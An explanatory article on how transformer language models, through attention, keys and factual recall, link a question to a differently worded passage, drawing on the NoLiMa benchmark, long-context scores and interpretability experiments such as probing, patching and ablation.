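# Where a language model links a question to a differently worded passage

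## The question, and how attention finds a passage

Large language models answer questions about texts that a user provides, such as a contract, a novel or a set of search results. The text and the question together make up the model's context. The model searches this context with attention, the core mechanism of the transformer, which is the network design most language models share. The search is easy when the question repeats words from the passage that answers it. Often the question uses different words, and the model has to supply a connection that appears nowhere in the context.

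Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) built a test from such cases in *NoLiMa*. In one item, the needle is a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. The researchers hide it in a haystack, a long text assembled from snippets of unrelated books, and ask the model which character has been to Dresden. The answer is Yuki because the opera house is in Dresden, but neither the needle nor the question mentions that fact. In another item, Yuki has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat fish-based meals. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which reuses these needles, notes that they lack part of the chain of inference. The model has to supply the missing part from its parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights during training.

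A bridging association is an unstated link between the question's wording and the passage's wording. It could enter the computation at different points. The model might retrieve Dresden while processing the sentence about the opera house, and store it there for later use. It might retrieve the opera house while processing the question about Dresden. Or it might do neither, and connect the two only when attention compares them. A correct answer is compatible with all of these, so telling them apart requires examining the network's internal computation.

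### How an attention head works

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel, since every later layer can use what one layer adds unless a layer in between deletes it. So the stream at the last token of "Semper Opera House" can come to hold the full name of the building, the fact that Yuki lives beside it, and perhaps the city, in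 addition to the token's own identity.

The attention part of a layer consists of heads that work in parallel. At the current position a head multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix W_Q to obtain a query, q, which represents what the head is looking for. At every position i that it can see, it uses two more matrices, W_K and W_V, to obtain a key kᵢ, which the query is to be matched against, and a value vᵢ, the content on offer. It then computes

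sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = W_O Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in the query, commonly 64 or 128. The first line scores each position by how well its key lines up with the query. The second applies the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The third averages the values using those weights, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

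Query and key weights thus determine where a head reads, while value and output weights determine what it writes, and what it writes need not match where it reads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki". In the paper's illustration, one head puts a weight of 0.30 on the tower but contributes nothing to the answer, because its output points in an unrelated direction, while another puts only 0.08 there and contributes strongly. For the Dresden question, the bridging association matters on the reading side, where it has to make a query from "Dresden" score well against a key from "Semper Opera House". Once the head has found the place, it can copy the name Yuki without using that association.

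The score also has to be high, because the weights sum to one and every token competes with all the others. Suppose one relevant token has score s and N irrelevant tokens each have score 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the relevant token receives the weight e^s/(e^s + N). With s = 10, this is about 0.96 at N = 1,000 and 0.41 at N = 32,000. With s = 4, it is about 0.05 at N = 1,000 and 0.002 at N = 32,000. These scores are invented, but it is plausible that literal repetition of a word scores higher than a looser association. If so, a link that the model finds in a paragraph can be lost in a book, even though its score is the same.

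When the text grows from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, a token needs an extra 3.5 points of score, the natural logarithm of 32, to keep the same weight. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that, in general, the relevant token needs a score advantage on the order of log N, where N is the number of tokens in the text. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves that a head cannot maintain this as the text keeps growing. If the head's parameters and the vectors it receives have bounded size, so do its scores, and beyond a certain length no single token can take nearly all the weight. *LaPA²* (2025) shows that when all scores follow the same distribution, a passage's expected share of the weight equals its share of the text's length. For a ten-token passage among 32,000 tokens, that is 0.03 per cent.

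Real text is harder than the toy example in some respects. Irrelevant tokens do not all score 0, and a longer text is more likely to contain one that scores well by chance. Some of the weight also goes to attention sinks, positions that absorb attention regardless of their relevance, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a fixed loss to sinks hurts more as the text grows. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick the right document out of 256, then tested it on collections of up to 10,000. As the collection grew, the right document's share of the attention output in layer 19 fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

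*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* observes that dilution need not change what a layer passes on. If the irrelevant positions write next to nothing, the normalisation step that follows can scale a faint signal back up. Rescaling could not restore the signal in the model that Gollapudi and colleagues studied. The total size of the layer's output hardly changed while the right document's share collapsed, so content from wrong documents had taken its place. Individual heads nevertheless ranked the right document first more often than the model named it. Low weight on a passage is therefore poor evidence that a head has failed to recognise it.

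### What the stored keys can contain

Language models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. Causal masking restricts attention to the current and earlier positions so that the model can't use the token it is trying to predict. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) state this formally in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, where the output at position i is a function of tokens 1 to i alone. The same holds for every vector inside the network at that position, since each layer uses only vectors that already follow this rule. Keys and values therefore never change once the model has computed them, so software stores them in the KV cache and compares each new token's query with the stored keys.

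In Yuki's case, if the question comes after the text, the keys at "Semper Opera House" are identical whether the user goes on to ask about Dresden, opera or fish. Gollapudi and colleagues rely on this when they process a collection of documents once, store the keys and values, and append one query after another. Earlier systems also put a copy of the query in front of the documents. Gollapudi and colleagues dropped that copy, even though it improves accuracy, because keys computed with one query in context cannot be reused for the next. If the question comes first, the keys can depend on it, and Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) find in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* that the model then works differently.

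When the question comes last, anything the model recalls while reading the passage is recalled without access to the question. The opera house has a city, a state, a country, an architect and a style, and the question could be about any of them. Wu and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons why training would produce a network that recalls such facts in advance. Under pre-caching, the network computes features that are useless for predicting the next token because they will be useful later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only features that help predict the next token, and the same features happen to be useful at later positions.

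To show that pre-caching is possible, Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a numerical task. At some steps the correct output was a sum of sines of the ten preceding inputs. A network this small can produce that sum only if it computes each sine when the input arrives, before it has any sign that the sum will be needed. The networks learned to do this, and even when the sum was needed at only one step in a hundred, their normalised error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for networks whose training blocked any correction from later positions to earlier ones and 1.26 for always answering zero. Small language models the size of GPT-2 performed almost as well with the blocked training as without it, which favours breadcrumbs, but the gap was no longer negligible for a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

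*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds circuit sharing as an explanation. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place also appears where it has no immediate use. On this view, blind recall of a landmark's city requires no foresight. "Dresden" is a good guess after "the Semper Opera House in", and weights that have learned to produce it there will tend to produce it whenever the name occurs. This is a reason to expect some recall at reading time, but it doesn't show that recall happens, and it applies better to well-known facts than to obscure ones.

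Depth is another limit, because the model can recall an association too late for the heads that search for the passage. A head in layer 10 computes its keys from the residual stream after layer 9. If the MLPs at the opera house's tokens do not produce Dresden until layer 15, no head up to and including layer 15 can match on it, while a head in layer 20 can. In the first layer, keys come from individual tokens, so no key there represents even the building's full name, which spans several tokens. The same limit applies to queries computed from the question.

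### Three accounts of the link

Apart from the scaling by √d, the attention score is x_q · M x_p, where x_q is the residual stream at the question, x_p is the residual stream at the passage, and M is the product of the head's query and key weights. The three possibilities differ in which of these factors encodes the association between question and passage.

On the reading-time account, earlier layers recall Dresden while processing the passage, so x_p and the key made from it already contain Dresden, and M only has to compare cities with cities. On the question-time account, the recall happens at the question's tokens, so the query contains the opera house, or a set of Dresden buildings that includes it, and M compares buildings with buildings. On the matching account, x_q contains only Dresden, x_p contains only the opera house, and M itself pairs them. The accounts differ in what x_q and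 x_p contain when they enter the head. If the key weights map the opera house to something that lines up with Dresden, that counts as matching, because no earlier layer had made the connection.

Matching does occur without prior recall. Elhage and colleagues found it in models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, where nothing can be recalled before the comparison. One head in these models links "in" back to an earlier "keep" and raises the probability of "mind", as in "keep it in mind". The knowledge that these words belong together is stored entirely in the head's weights. It is doubtful how well this would scale to the world's landmarks, because M can use no more independent directions than the query has entries, which is 64 or 128, while the residual stream in a large model may have tens of thousands of dimensions. This limit doesn't rule it out, since several heads could each store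 some of the links.

Recalling a city from a landmark is also easier than recalling the landmark from the city, because a city has many landmarks. Modarressi and colleagues chose needles whose keyword points uniquely to the question's keyword, but the question's keyword need not point uniquely back to the needle's. A model that starts from the opera house has only one city to recall. Starting from Dresden, it would have to recall palaces, churches, museums and bridges, and a question about Saxony, which the test also includes, would widen the list further. All of these would have to fit into one query. However, the question's tokens can attend to the text, so early layers might pick up some hint of which buildings it mentions. It also helps that these tokens can encode that the question is about a place. The asymmetry is weaker for the vegan needle, because veganism rules out many foods and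 a person might avoid fish for several reasons.

### Probing, patching and ablation

Probing tests whether information can be read off an internal vector. The experimenter trains a simple classifier to predict, say, a landmark's city from the residual stream at the landmark's last token. If the classifier succeeds on landmarks left out of its training, the vector probably contains the city. Testing on new landmarks matters because, as Wu and colleagues warn, a probe can learn the task by itself and so overstate what the model has computed. For example, a probe trained on the Semper Opera House with the label "Dresden" may have memorised the pair. Even a sound probe does not show whether any attention head uses the information.

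Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies a vector from the first run into the second, and looks for a change in the output. Sen Sharma and colleagues patch the queries of attention heads and find that patching one head is often not enough, because other heads restore the old answer. They therefore search for a set of heads to patch together. The result also depends on the layer. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models count needles in a text. Restoring the needles' original vectors in a damaged input had an effect of 47 to 50 per cent at the first layer, but less than 5 per cent after layer 23 in a Qwen model and layer 18 in a Gemma model, presumably because the information had already reached later positions. A patch that has no effect at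 layer 30 is therefore not evidence that the passage never held the information. Patching the whole residual stream also doesn't separate the landmark's city from its name, because it copies both.

Ablation removes a component to see which abilities are lost. Sen Sharma and colleagues restrict the chosen heads so that the last token can attend only to a marker at the start of the text. Gema and colleagues replace each chosen head's query with its average over a sample of prompts, so that later layers still receive the kind of input they normally do. Losing an ability shows that it depended on the component, but not what the component computed. The result means little unless ablating random heads does less harm and unrelated abilities survive. Heads can also be important as a group. When Gema and colleagues compared their ranking of heads in one model with a ranking from patching, only two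 heads appeared in both top tens.

With these tools the three accounts lead to different expectations, at least for some experiments:

| Intervention | Reading-time account | Question-time account | Matching account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the opera house's keys with those of a landmark in another city | Attention follows the keys | Attention follows the keys | Attention follows the keys |
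| Patch the query from a Dresden question into a question about another city | Attention moves to any landmark whose key contains Dresden | Attention moves to the buildings that the query already contains | Attention moves to the landmarks that the head's weights pair with Dresden |
| Block recall of the city at the passage's tokens | The search fails | The search still works | The search still works |
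| Block recall of landmarks at the question's tokens | The search still works | The search fails | The search still works |

Exchanging keys is the least informative of the four. On all three accounts, the key has to identify the passage somehow, so a successful exchange shows that the selection depends on keys but not whether they encode a city or only a building. The exchange is more informative if the substitute key comes from another, obscure building in Dresden. On the reading-time account, that key should work as well as the original, provided the model recalls the city when it reads the obscure name. On the question-time account, it should work only if the query happens to cover that building too. Patching the query can be refined in the same way, because a query that contains only "Dresden" should work even in texts about buildings that would not be on any list the model made at the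 question.

Blocking recall separates the accounts more sharply, but it is hard to do cleanly. The early MLPs that would recall Dresden may also help to assemble the name "Semper Opera House" from its tokens, and a model that can't assemble the name will fail whichever account is right. The result is also ambiguous if the search still succeeds. Different heads may work in different ways, and when recall is blocked only at the passage, the model may fall back on recall at the question that it would not otherwise have needed. Success would point to matching alone only if recall were blocked in both places at once.

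## Questions that share no words with the passage: the NoLiMa benchmark

NoLiMa, the benchmark that contains the Dresden question, scores only the final answer. It still shows when models fail to use a bridging association, and its control conditions rule out some simpler explanations for the failures.

### How the test works

Modarressi and colleagues wrote five needle templates. In one, a character lives next to a landmark. In others, the character is an engineer living in a particular city, has finally seen a famous painting, or turns out to be vegan or lactose intolerant. A few sets of keywords per template and two word orders give 58 pairs of question and needle. For the needle about the opera house, a one-hop question asks who has been to Dresden, and a two-hop question asks who has been to Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden. The hops are the steps a person would spell out,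 but a network that has learned to associate the opera house directly with Saxony would need only one.

The link had to be unique, so the researchers could not use keywords such as Cambridge, since several countries have a city of that name. They also tried to avoid place names whose spelling gives away the country. To measure the remaining overlap in wording, they computed the fraction of a question's words that also occur in the text that answers it. This was about 7 per cent for NoLiMa and 90 per cent for the original needle-in-a-haystack test.

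The researchers also checked the haystack for accidental answers, since a novel may mention a character who has been to Dresden. For each question keyword, they used an embedding model, which represents words as vectors, to list the 20 most similar words in the haystack. They inspected these by hand and deleted sentences containing words too similar to the keyword. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, then read the text in pieces of about 250 tokens and flagged possible answers, which one of the researchers reviewed. To test the model's screening, they planted each needle in 100 such pieces, and the model recognised it 99.8 per cent of the time.

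The finished haystacks consist of short snippets from ten openly licensed books, joined in random order so that a model can't rely on having memorised a book. The researchers test each needle at 26 evenly spaced positions in each of five haystacks, so the 58 pairs give 7,540 tests per text length. A model's base score is its accuracy in short texts. To calculate it, the researchers take the best average for each pair among 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. The effective length is the longest text at which the model's score stays above 85 per cent of its base score.

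### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The main evaluation covered 13 models, most of them from 2024. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them lost at least half of their base score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3 to 69.7, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.3 to 42.7. Modarressi and colleagues later added some models from 2025. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 79.8, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off scored 48.4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 24.5. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 64.7.

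More recent models do better, at least on part of the test. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reuses only the dietary needles, with 16 cases for each combination of model, length and number of hops. One-hop questions ask who cannot have milk or fish-based meals, and two-hop questions replace these with a cappuccino and brandade, a salted cod dish. The paper measures length in characters, and a million characters are roughly 240,000 tokens. The table shows how many of the 16 answers were correct when the prompt asked for the answer alone, with one-hop results before the slash and two-hop results after it.

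| Model | 100,000 characters | 500,000 characters | 1,000,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 14 | 15 / 14 | too long for the model |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 14 | 14 / 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 / 13 | 12 / 6 | too long for the model |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 / 13 | 16 / 11 | 16 / 13 |
| GPT-5 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 15 |

These cases are much easier than the rest of the benchmark, so GPT-5's results don't show that it would solve the whole thing. At 500,000 characters, or about 120,000 tokens, GPT-4o answers 29 of the 32 questions here, or 91 per cent, but it scored 56.0 on all the needles at a similar length. GPT-4.1 gets 94 per cent here and scored 64.7 on all the needles. GPT-5 still does better than GPT-4.1 at the longest setting, so some of the progress is probably real, but it is uneven. At a million characters, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, answered 8 one-hop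 and 4 two-hop questions out of 16.

The newest scores are the hardest to interpret as evidence of where the link arises. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they respond, and may do so even when asked for only the answer. The older results for Llama 3.3 70B are more useful here because the model answered directly and the researchers varied the question in several ways.

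### What the different questions isolate

A direct question repeats the needle's keyword and asks, in effect, who lives next to the Semper Opera House. A multiple-choice question still asks who has been to Dresden but lists four names, three from the haystack and the right one from the needle. Llama 3.3 70B scored as follows:

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
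| Direct | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One-hop | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One-hop, multiple choice | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two-hop | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two-hop, multiple choice | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

NoLiMa's question comes after the text, so the needle's keys are the same whichever question is asked. The score of 98.5 therefore shows that, even at 32,000 tokens, those keys are good enough for a query that mentions the opera house, and that the model can then copy the name. In short texts the same model scores 97.7 on one-hop questions and 96.7 on two-hop questions, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the lower scores either. The drop from 98.5 to 56.2 comes from asking about the city instead of the building when a lot of other text competes for attention.

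All three accounts are consistent with that drop in accuracy. The keys might represent Dresden more weakly than the building itself, the query might represent Dresden's buildings only imprecisely, or the head's weights might pair city and building only loosely. In each case the right passage would get a positive but modest score, too low to stand out when attention is spread over a long text.

The further drop to 25.9 for two-hop questions doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. A model that recalls facts while reading would more readily recall a landmark's city than its state, and one that starts from the question would have more landmarks to look for. The two sets of questions also use somewhat different needles, because only some keyword sets include both kinds of question. The larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 23.8 on two-hop questions at this length, slightly below the 26.4 scored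 by Llama 3.1 70B.

Multiple choice raises the one-hop score from 56.2 to 93.1 and the two-hop score from 25.9 to 87.2. Some of this gain is luck, since random guesses among four names are right a quarter of the time. If Llama guessed whenever it could not work out the answer, it worked out about 91 per cent of the one-hop questions and 83 per cent of the two-hop questions, so most of the improvement remains after correcting for guessing. With the names given, the model can search for the word "Yuki" and then check which of a few passages relates to Dresden, instead of searching the entire text for something related to Dresden. This suggests that the model can still make the association at 32,000 tokens and that it fails the open question mainly because it doesn't find the right passage. The evidence would be stronger if the four candidates were more alike. Only Yuki's sentence was written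 to mention a landmark or a diet, so the model may have reached some of the correct answers by elimination.

Another reason not to attribute the whole decline to search is that length can impair what a model does with a passage after finding it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the evidence for a problem from the question with up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text. When asked in a separate test to recite the evidence, Llama 3.1 8B did so word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam-style questions, but its accuracy on those questions was 24.2 per cent lower than with short inputs. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The multiple-choice scores in NoLiMa limit how much of the decline this effect can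 explain, because those questions involve the same inference at the same length.

Modarressi and colleagues also tested the effects of text length and needle distance separately. They placed needles only within the last 2,000 tokens and varied how much text came before those tokens. For two-hop questions, Llama's accuracy was roughly constant across these positions but fell as the text got longer. Competition from other tokens explains this drop better than distance does, since the needles stayed within the same distance of the question.

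Another variation adds a sentence that repeats the question's keyword but is irrelevant to the answer, such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper." With this distractor, GPT-4o's effective length falls from 8,000 tokens to 1,000, so the search evidently still matches the word "Dresden" in the text. This counts against an extreme version of the question-time account, in which the question's tokens replace the city with its landmarks before any head searches the text. It is compatible with a query that contains both the city and its landmarks, and with different heads searching for different things. The effect is unsurprising on the reading-time account, because the token "Dresden" itself should match at least as well as a token from which the model has recalled the city.

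### Why word order matters

Each template comes in a default order, where the character precedes the keyword, as in "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House," and an inverted order, where the keyword comes first, as in "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives." Modarressi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B do worse with inverted needles, although the two sentences mean the same thing.

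Modarressi and colleagues explain the difference between the two orders by causal masking. To answer, a model must link Dresden to the opera house and also bind the opera house to Yuki, meaning that the vectors at one of them include information about the other. In the default order, the model has already read "Yuki" when it reaches "Semper Opera House", so the landmark's tokens can take in the name. A head that matches Dresden to the landmark then finds the answer in the same place. In the inverted order, the landmark's tokens come before the name and can't contain it. A head that attends to them retrieves information about a building in Dresden, but not about who lives beside it. The model must then, they argue, rely on weaker signals at the character's name, which get lost more easily in long texts. They did not test this mechanistically and leave deeper analysis to further study.

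The inverted order leaves at least two routes to the answer. A head could match Dresden to the name, or to a later token such as "lives", if those tokens have taken in enough information about the opera house. Or one head could attend to the landmark and copy its identity to the question, and a head in a later layer could use that identity to find the name bound to it. The second route takes an extra attention step, so the first match has to happen early enough to leave layers for the second.

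The results on direct questions are a partial check on the explanation. If the score of 98.5 comes from equal numbers of needles in each order, accuracy on the inverted half must be at least 97 per cent, even if the default half was perfect. So the binding between Yuki and the opera house is available in the inverted order too, and the model can use it at 32,000 tokens when the question names the building. Inversion seems to be a serious handicap only when the question does not name the building. It may still be a small handicap for direct questions, hidden by the large margin that a literal match provides.

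Each account's implications for the inverted sentence depend on what has to reach the name. On the reading-time account, the model recalls Dresden at the landmark's tokens, and the key there contains the city in either order. For the question to match at "Yuki", Dresden has to get there too. Either attention copies the city from the landmark after the model has recalled it, or attention copies the building first and the model recalls the city at the name. Both take extra layers, and in both cases a probe trained to read cities should find Dresden at "Yuki" or just after it. If Dresden didn't reach the name, the model would have to take the longer route through the landmark. The account therefore implies that inversion makes the question harder, especially for associations that the model recalls in later layers, since fewer layers are then left for copying.

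The question-time account requires less of the passage because the query already contains the opera house. "Yuki" only has to be bound to the building, and the city need not be represented there. If the query contained the opera house as clearly as a direct question does, inversion should matter as little as it does for direct questions. The poorer results with inverted needles count somewhat against a version of this account in which the model recalls exactly the right landmark. They fit better with a query spread over many Dresden buildings, which would match each one weakly and so be more likely to miss a faint binding.

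On the matching account, the effect of inversion depends on how the network represents the building at each position. The building's identity is likely to be prominent at the landmark's own tokens. At "Yuki" it is one detail about a person, and the network may store it in a different form. Weights that fit the landmark's tokens might then fit the name's tokens poorly, in which case inversion would hurt performance. But the same weights might work equally well at both positions if the network copies the building's identity unchanged, so this account gives the least definite prediction of the effect's size.

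All three accounts can therefore explain why the default order is easier. The benchmark scores can't be used to distinguish between them, but measurements at the character's name could be. The reading-time account gains support if Dresden is readable at the name in the inverted sentence, and removing it makes the search fail while the name stays bound to the opera house. If the search works with only the building's identity at the name, recall at reading time isn't necessary, although question-time recall and matching would both remain possible.

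### Chain of thought and added tags

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For the Dresden question, it could write that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden, or list some of the city's landmarks. Once it has written the building's name, it can look for the same name in the passage. Modarressi and colleagues allowed at most three sentences of reasoning. At 32,000 tokens, the prompting raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 56.2 to 60.6 on one-hop questions and from 25.9 to 34.3 on two-hop questions. The gains were larger at 16,000 tokens, where the scores rose from 73.2 to 82.6 and from 42.7 to 56.7, respectively.

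Modarressi and colleagues think these gains are modest because each question offers a single clue and can't be broken into simpler parts. Even models trained to reason at length had trouble with the ten hardest pairs in long texts. OpenAI's o1, limited to 1,536 generated tokens, scored 99.9 in short texts, 92.0 at 4,000 tokens and 31.1 at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, Llama scored 10.1 with chain of thought and 8.9 without it.

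*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reports larger gains on its dietary needles, averaged over models. Chain of thought improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on one-hop questions and 27.2 on two-hop questions, compared with a prompt that required the answer and the supporting line numbers in a fixed format. But the chain-of-thought prompt also dropped the line numbers and the format. When the researchers kept both and added only a brief explanation, the gains shrank to 2.2 and 12.3 points. The second comparison better estimates the effect of the written reasoning, and it still shows a clear benefit for two-hop questions.

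These gains don't show where a model makes the link when it answers immediately. If the unaided model depends on Dresden being in the keys, it may fail a question about Saxony until it writes "Dresden". If it depends on recalling landmarks at the question, writing gives it more steps to recall them. On the matching account, writing the landmark lets the model use a literal match instead of a loose association. A correct explanation doesn't show the order of events either, because the model may have found Yuki's sentence first and then described the connection.

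Tags change the text instead. Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, had a language model label pieces of the NoLiMa haystacks with categories such as "Buildings & Landmarks" or "Foods". The needle about the opera house then sits between two landmark tags. The prompt defines the categories and advises the model that tagged sections are more likely to contain the answer. Pal and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic at 32,000 tokens:

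| Condition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| No tags or definitions | 32.67 | 45.56 |
| Definitions in the prompt, no tags | 36.45 | 49.93 |
| Definitions, and tags from a standard entity recogniser | 34.63 | 47.88 |
| Definitions, and tags based on NoLiMa's categories | 38.50 | 52.39 |

The best condition improves on the baseline by 5.8 and 6.8 points, which Pal and colleagues report as a relative improvement of up to 17 per cent. Definitions alone, without tags, produce close to two thirds of the improvement. The best tags also use privileged information, because their categories come from the benchmark's own keyword types. Tags from the standard recogniser, which uses general categories such as persons, organisations and dates, did worse than definitions without tags.

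A landmark tag labels the opera house as a building but doesn't link it to Dresden, so it narrows the search while the model still has to connect building and city. A narrower search would help on any of the three accounts. The tags may also affect more than how the model reads the passage. The opening tag precedes the needle, so it can change the needle's keys, but the tag definitions precede the entire text and can affect how the model processes both the text and the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had its reasoning mode on, so it could use the tags in its written reasoning.

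A more direct aid is to state the missing fact. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* adds a sentence to the haystack saying that brandade is a fish-based dish, or that a cappuccino contains steamed milk. Accuracy on two-hop questions, averaged over models, was then 76.2 per cent. In another version the added sentence is false, such as one saying that falafel contains minced lamb, and the correct answer follows from the text instead of from common knowledge. Accuracy was still 69.2 per cent, so models can often use a link that they can't have recalled from training. However, the added sentence repeats a word from the question, providing a literal match that NoLiMa's original needles lack.

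## What a token's representation holds after it is read

On the reading-time account, the vectors for "Semper Opera House" already contain the city when the question about Dresden arrives. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on how models complete factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Here the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the attribute the model should supply is Apple. Because the subject comes first, any information about Apple in the subject's vectors must have been recalled before the model read the relation.

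### Enrichment of the subject

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly. To trace how information reaches the last token, they blocked its attention to the subject in a window of neighbouring layers, nine for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. This method, which they call attention knockout, sets the attention scores to minus infinity so that the weights become zero. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the rest of the sentence, which carries the relation, in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject, which arrives after the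 subject's vectors have passed through many layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeats the knockout in English and other languages and finds that both kinds of information reach the last token in layers 10 to 20.

To see what the subject's vectors contain by then, Geva and colleagues took the vector at the subject's last token and applied the output matrix that normally turns a final vector into predictions. For "Iron Man", the 50 highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2 included Marvel, Stark and armor. They then collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, removed common words, and calculated the percentage of the 50 tokens that appeared in the remaining text. This percentage, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, far above the rate at the subject's first token or at the token after the subject. The average of the subject's input vectors, before any layer had acted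 on them, scored only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. So the layers add most of the attributes, which Geva and colleagues call enrichment.

The early MLPs add most of this information. Setting the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero for ten consecutive early layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

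The attributes rate counts related words, which need not be correct facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens include Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok. An opera house's tokens could score well by including Germany, music and Leipzig, even if they didn't identify Dresden as its city. The attribute needed to complete a sentence is also often far down the list. When attention later extracted the right answer, that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's projection, out of some 50,000 tokens. A few very poor ranks may dominate that average. Geva and colleagues also warn that the projection is only approximate, especially in early layers, so a city could be present in a form that the output matrix doesn't reveal.

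*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tests more directly for facts that a prompt doesn't ask about. It compares how well linear probes can read a chemical element's group in the periodic table from prompts about its group and from prompts about its atomic number. The probes did equally well with both in early and middle layers, but in later layers the group became much harder to read from prompts about the atomic number. The model therefore seems to recall a related fact that the prompt doesn't ask for, and the fact then becomes less readable in later layers. Testing two less closely related attributes, such as a landmark's city and its architect, would give stronger evidence, since an element's atomic number determines its group.

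### Where later studies find the recall

Newer models also enrich subjects, but no single layer contains a given fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first copied the name's vector from one layer into all later layers, so nothing more could be added to it, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. Then they tried skipping layers before that point, giving the skipped layers vectors from a similar sentence about somebody else so they could contribute nothing useful. In their example, the sentence is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the substitute is Bill Gates. Merkel's vector can skip straight to layer 4, but if it skips to layer 5, the model answers "English".

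For most facts, the necessary layers ended in the early-to-middle part of the network. There was usually more than one, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the set the model normally uses. These alternatives complicate any attempt to test the reading-time account by blocking recall. If an experimenter disables the early MLPs at the opera house's tokens and the search for Dresden still works, later layers may have recalled the city instead. Some prompts also put the relation first, as the Merkel sentence does, so the name's tokens could attend to the words "mother tongue". Those prompts are weaker evidence of what a model recalls before it reads the question.

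*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds a similar spread in a different kind of network, which fills in masked words instead of predicting text strictly from left to right. Restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 at the subject had an effect of 0.78, though no single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03. Restoring the attention in layer 0 had an effect of 0.24, and restoring both had an effect of 0.94. These results are consistent with attention assembling the name first and the MLPs then retrieving facts about it.

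The location also varies between models and names. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs have the largest causal effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama models, while early attention has the largest effect in models based on Qwen. When the subject is a single token, the token just after it becomes more important in every model tested, perhaps because the name has too few positions for gathering information. If the same holds for a passage in a long text, the city of a landmark with a very short name might appear in the key one token after the name, where an experimenter who examined only the name would miss it.

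### Why a model would recall facts it does not yet need

After "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", the next token may well be a full stop, and knowing the city doesn't help predict it. If the model recalls the city anyway, it may have learned to do so because the feature is useful later (pre-caching) or because it helps with immediate predictions (breadcrumbs).

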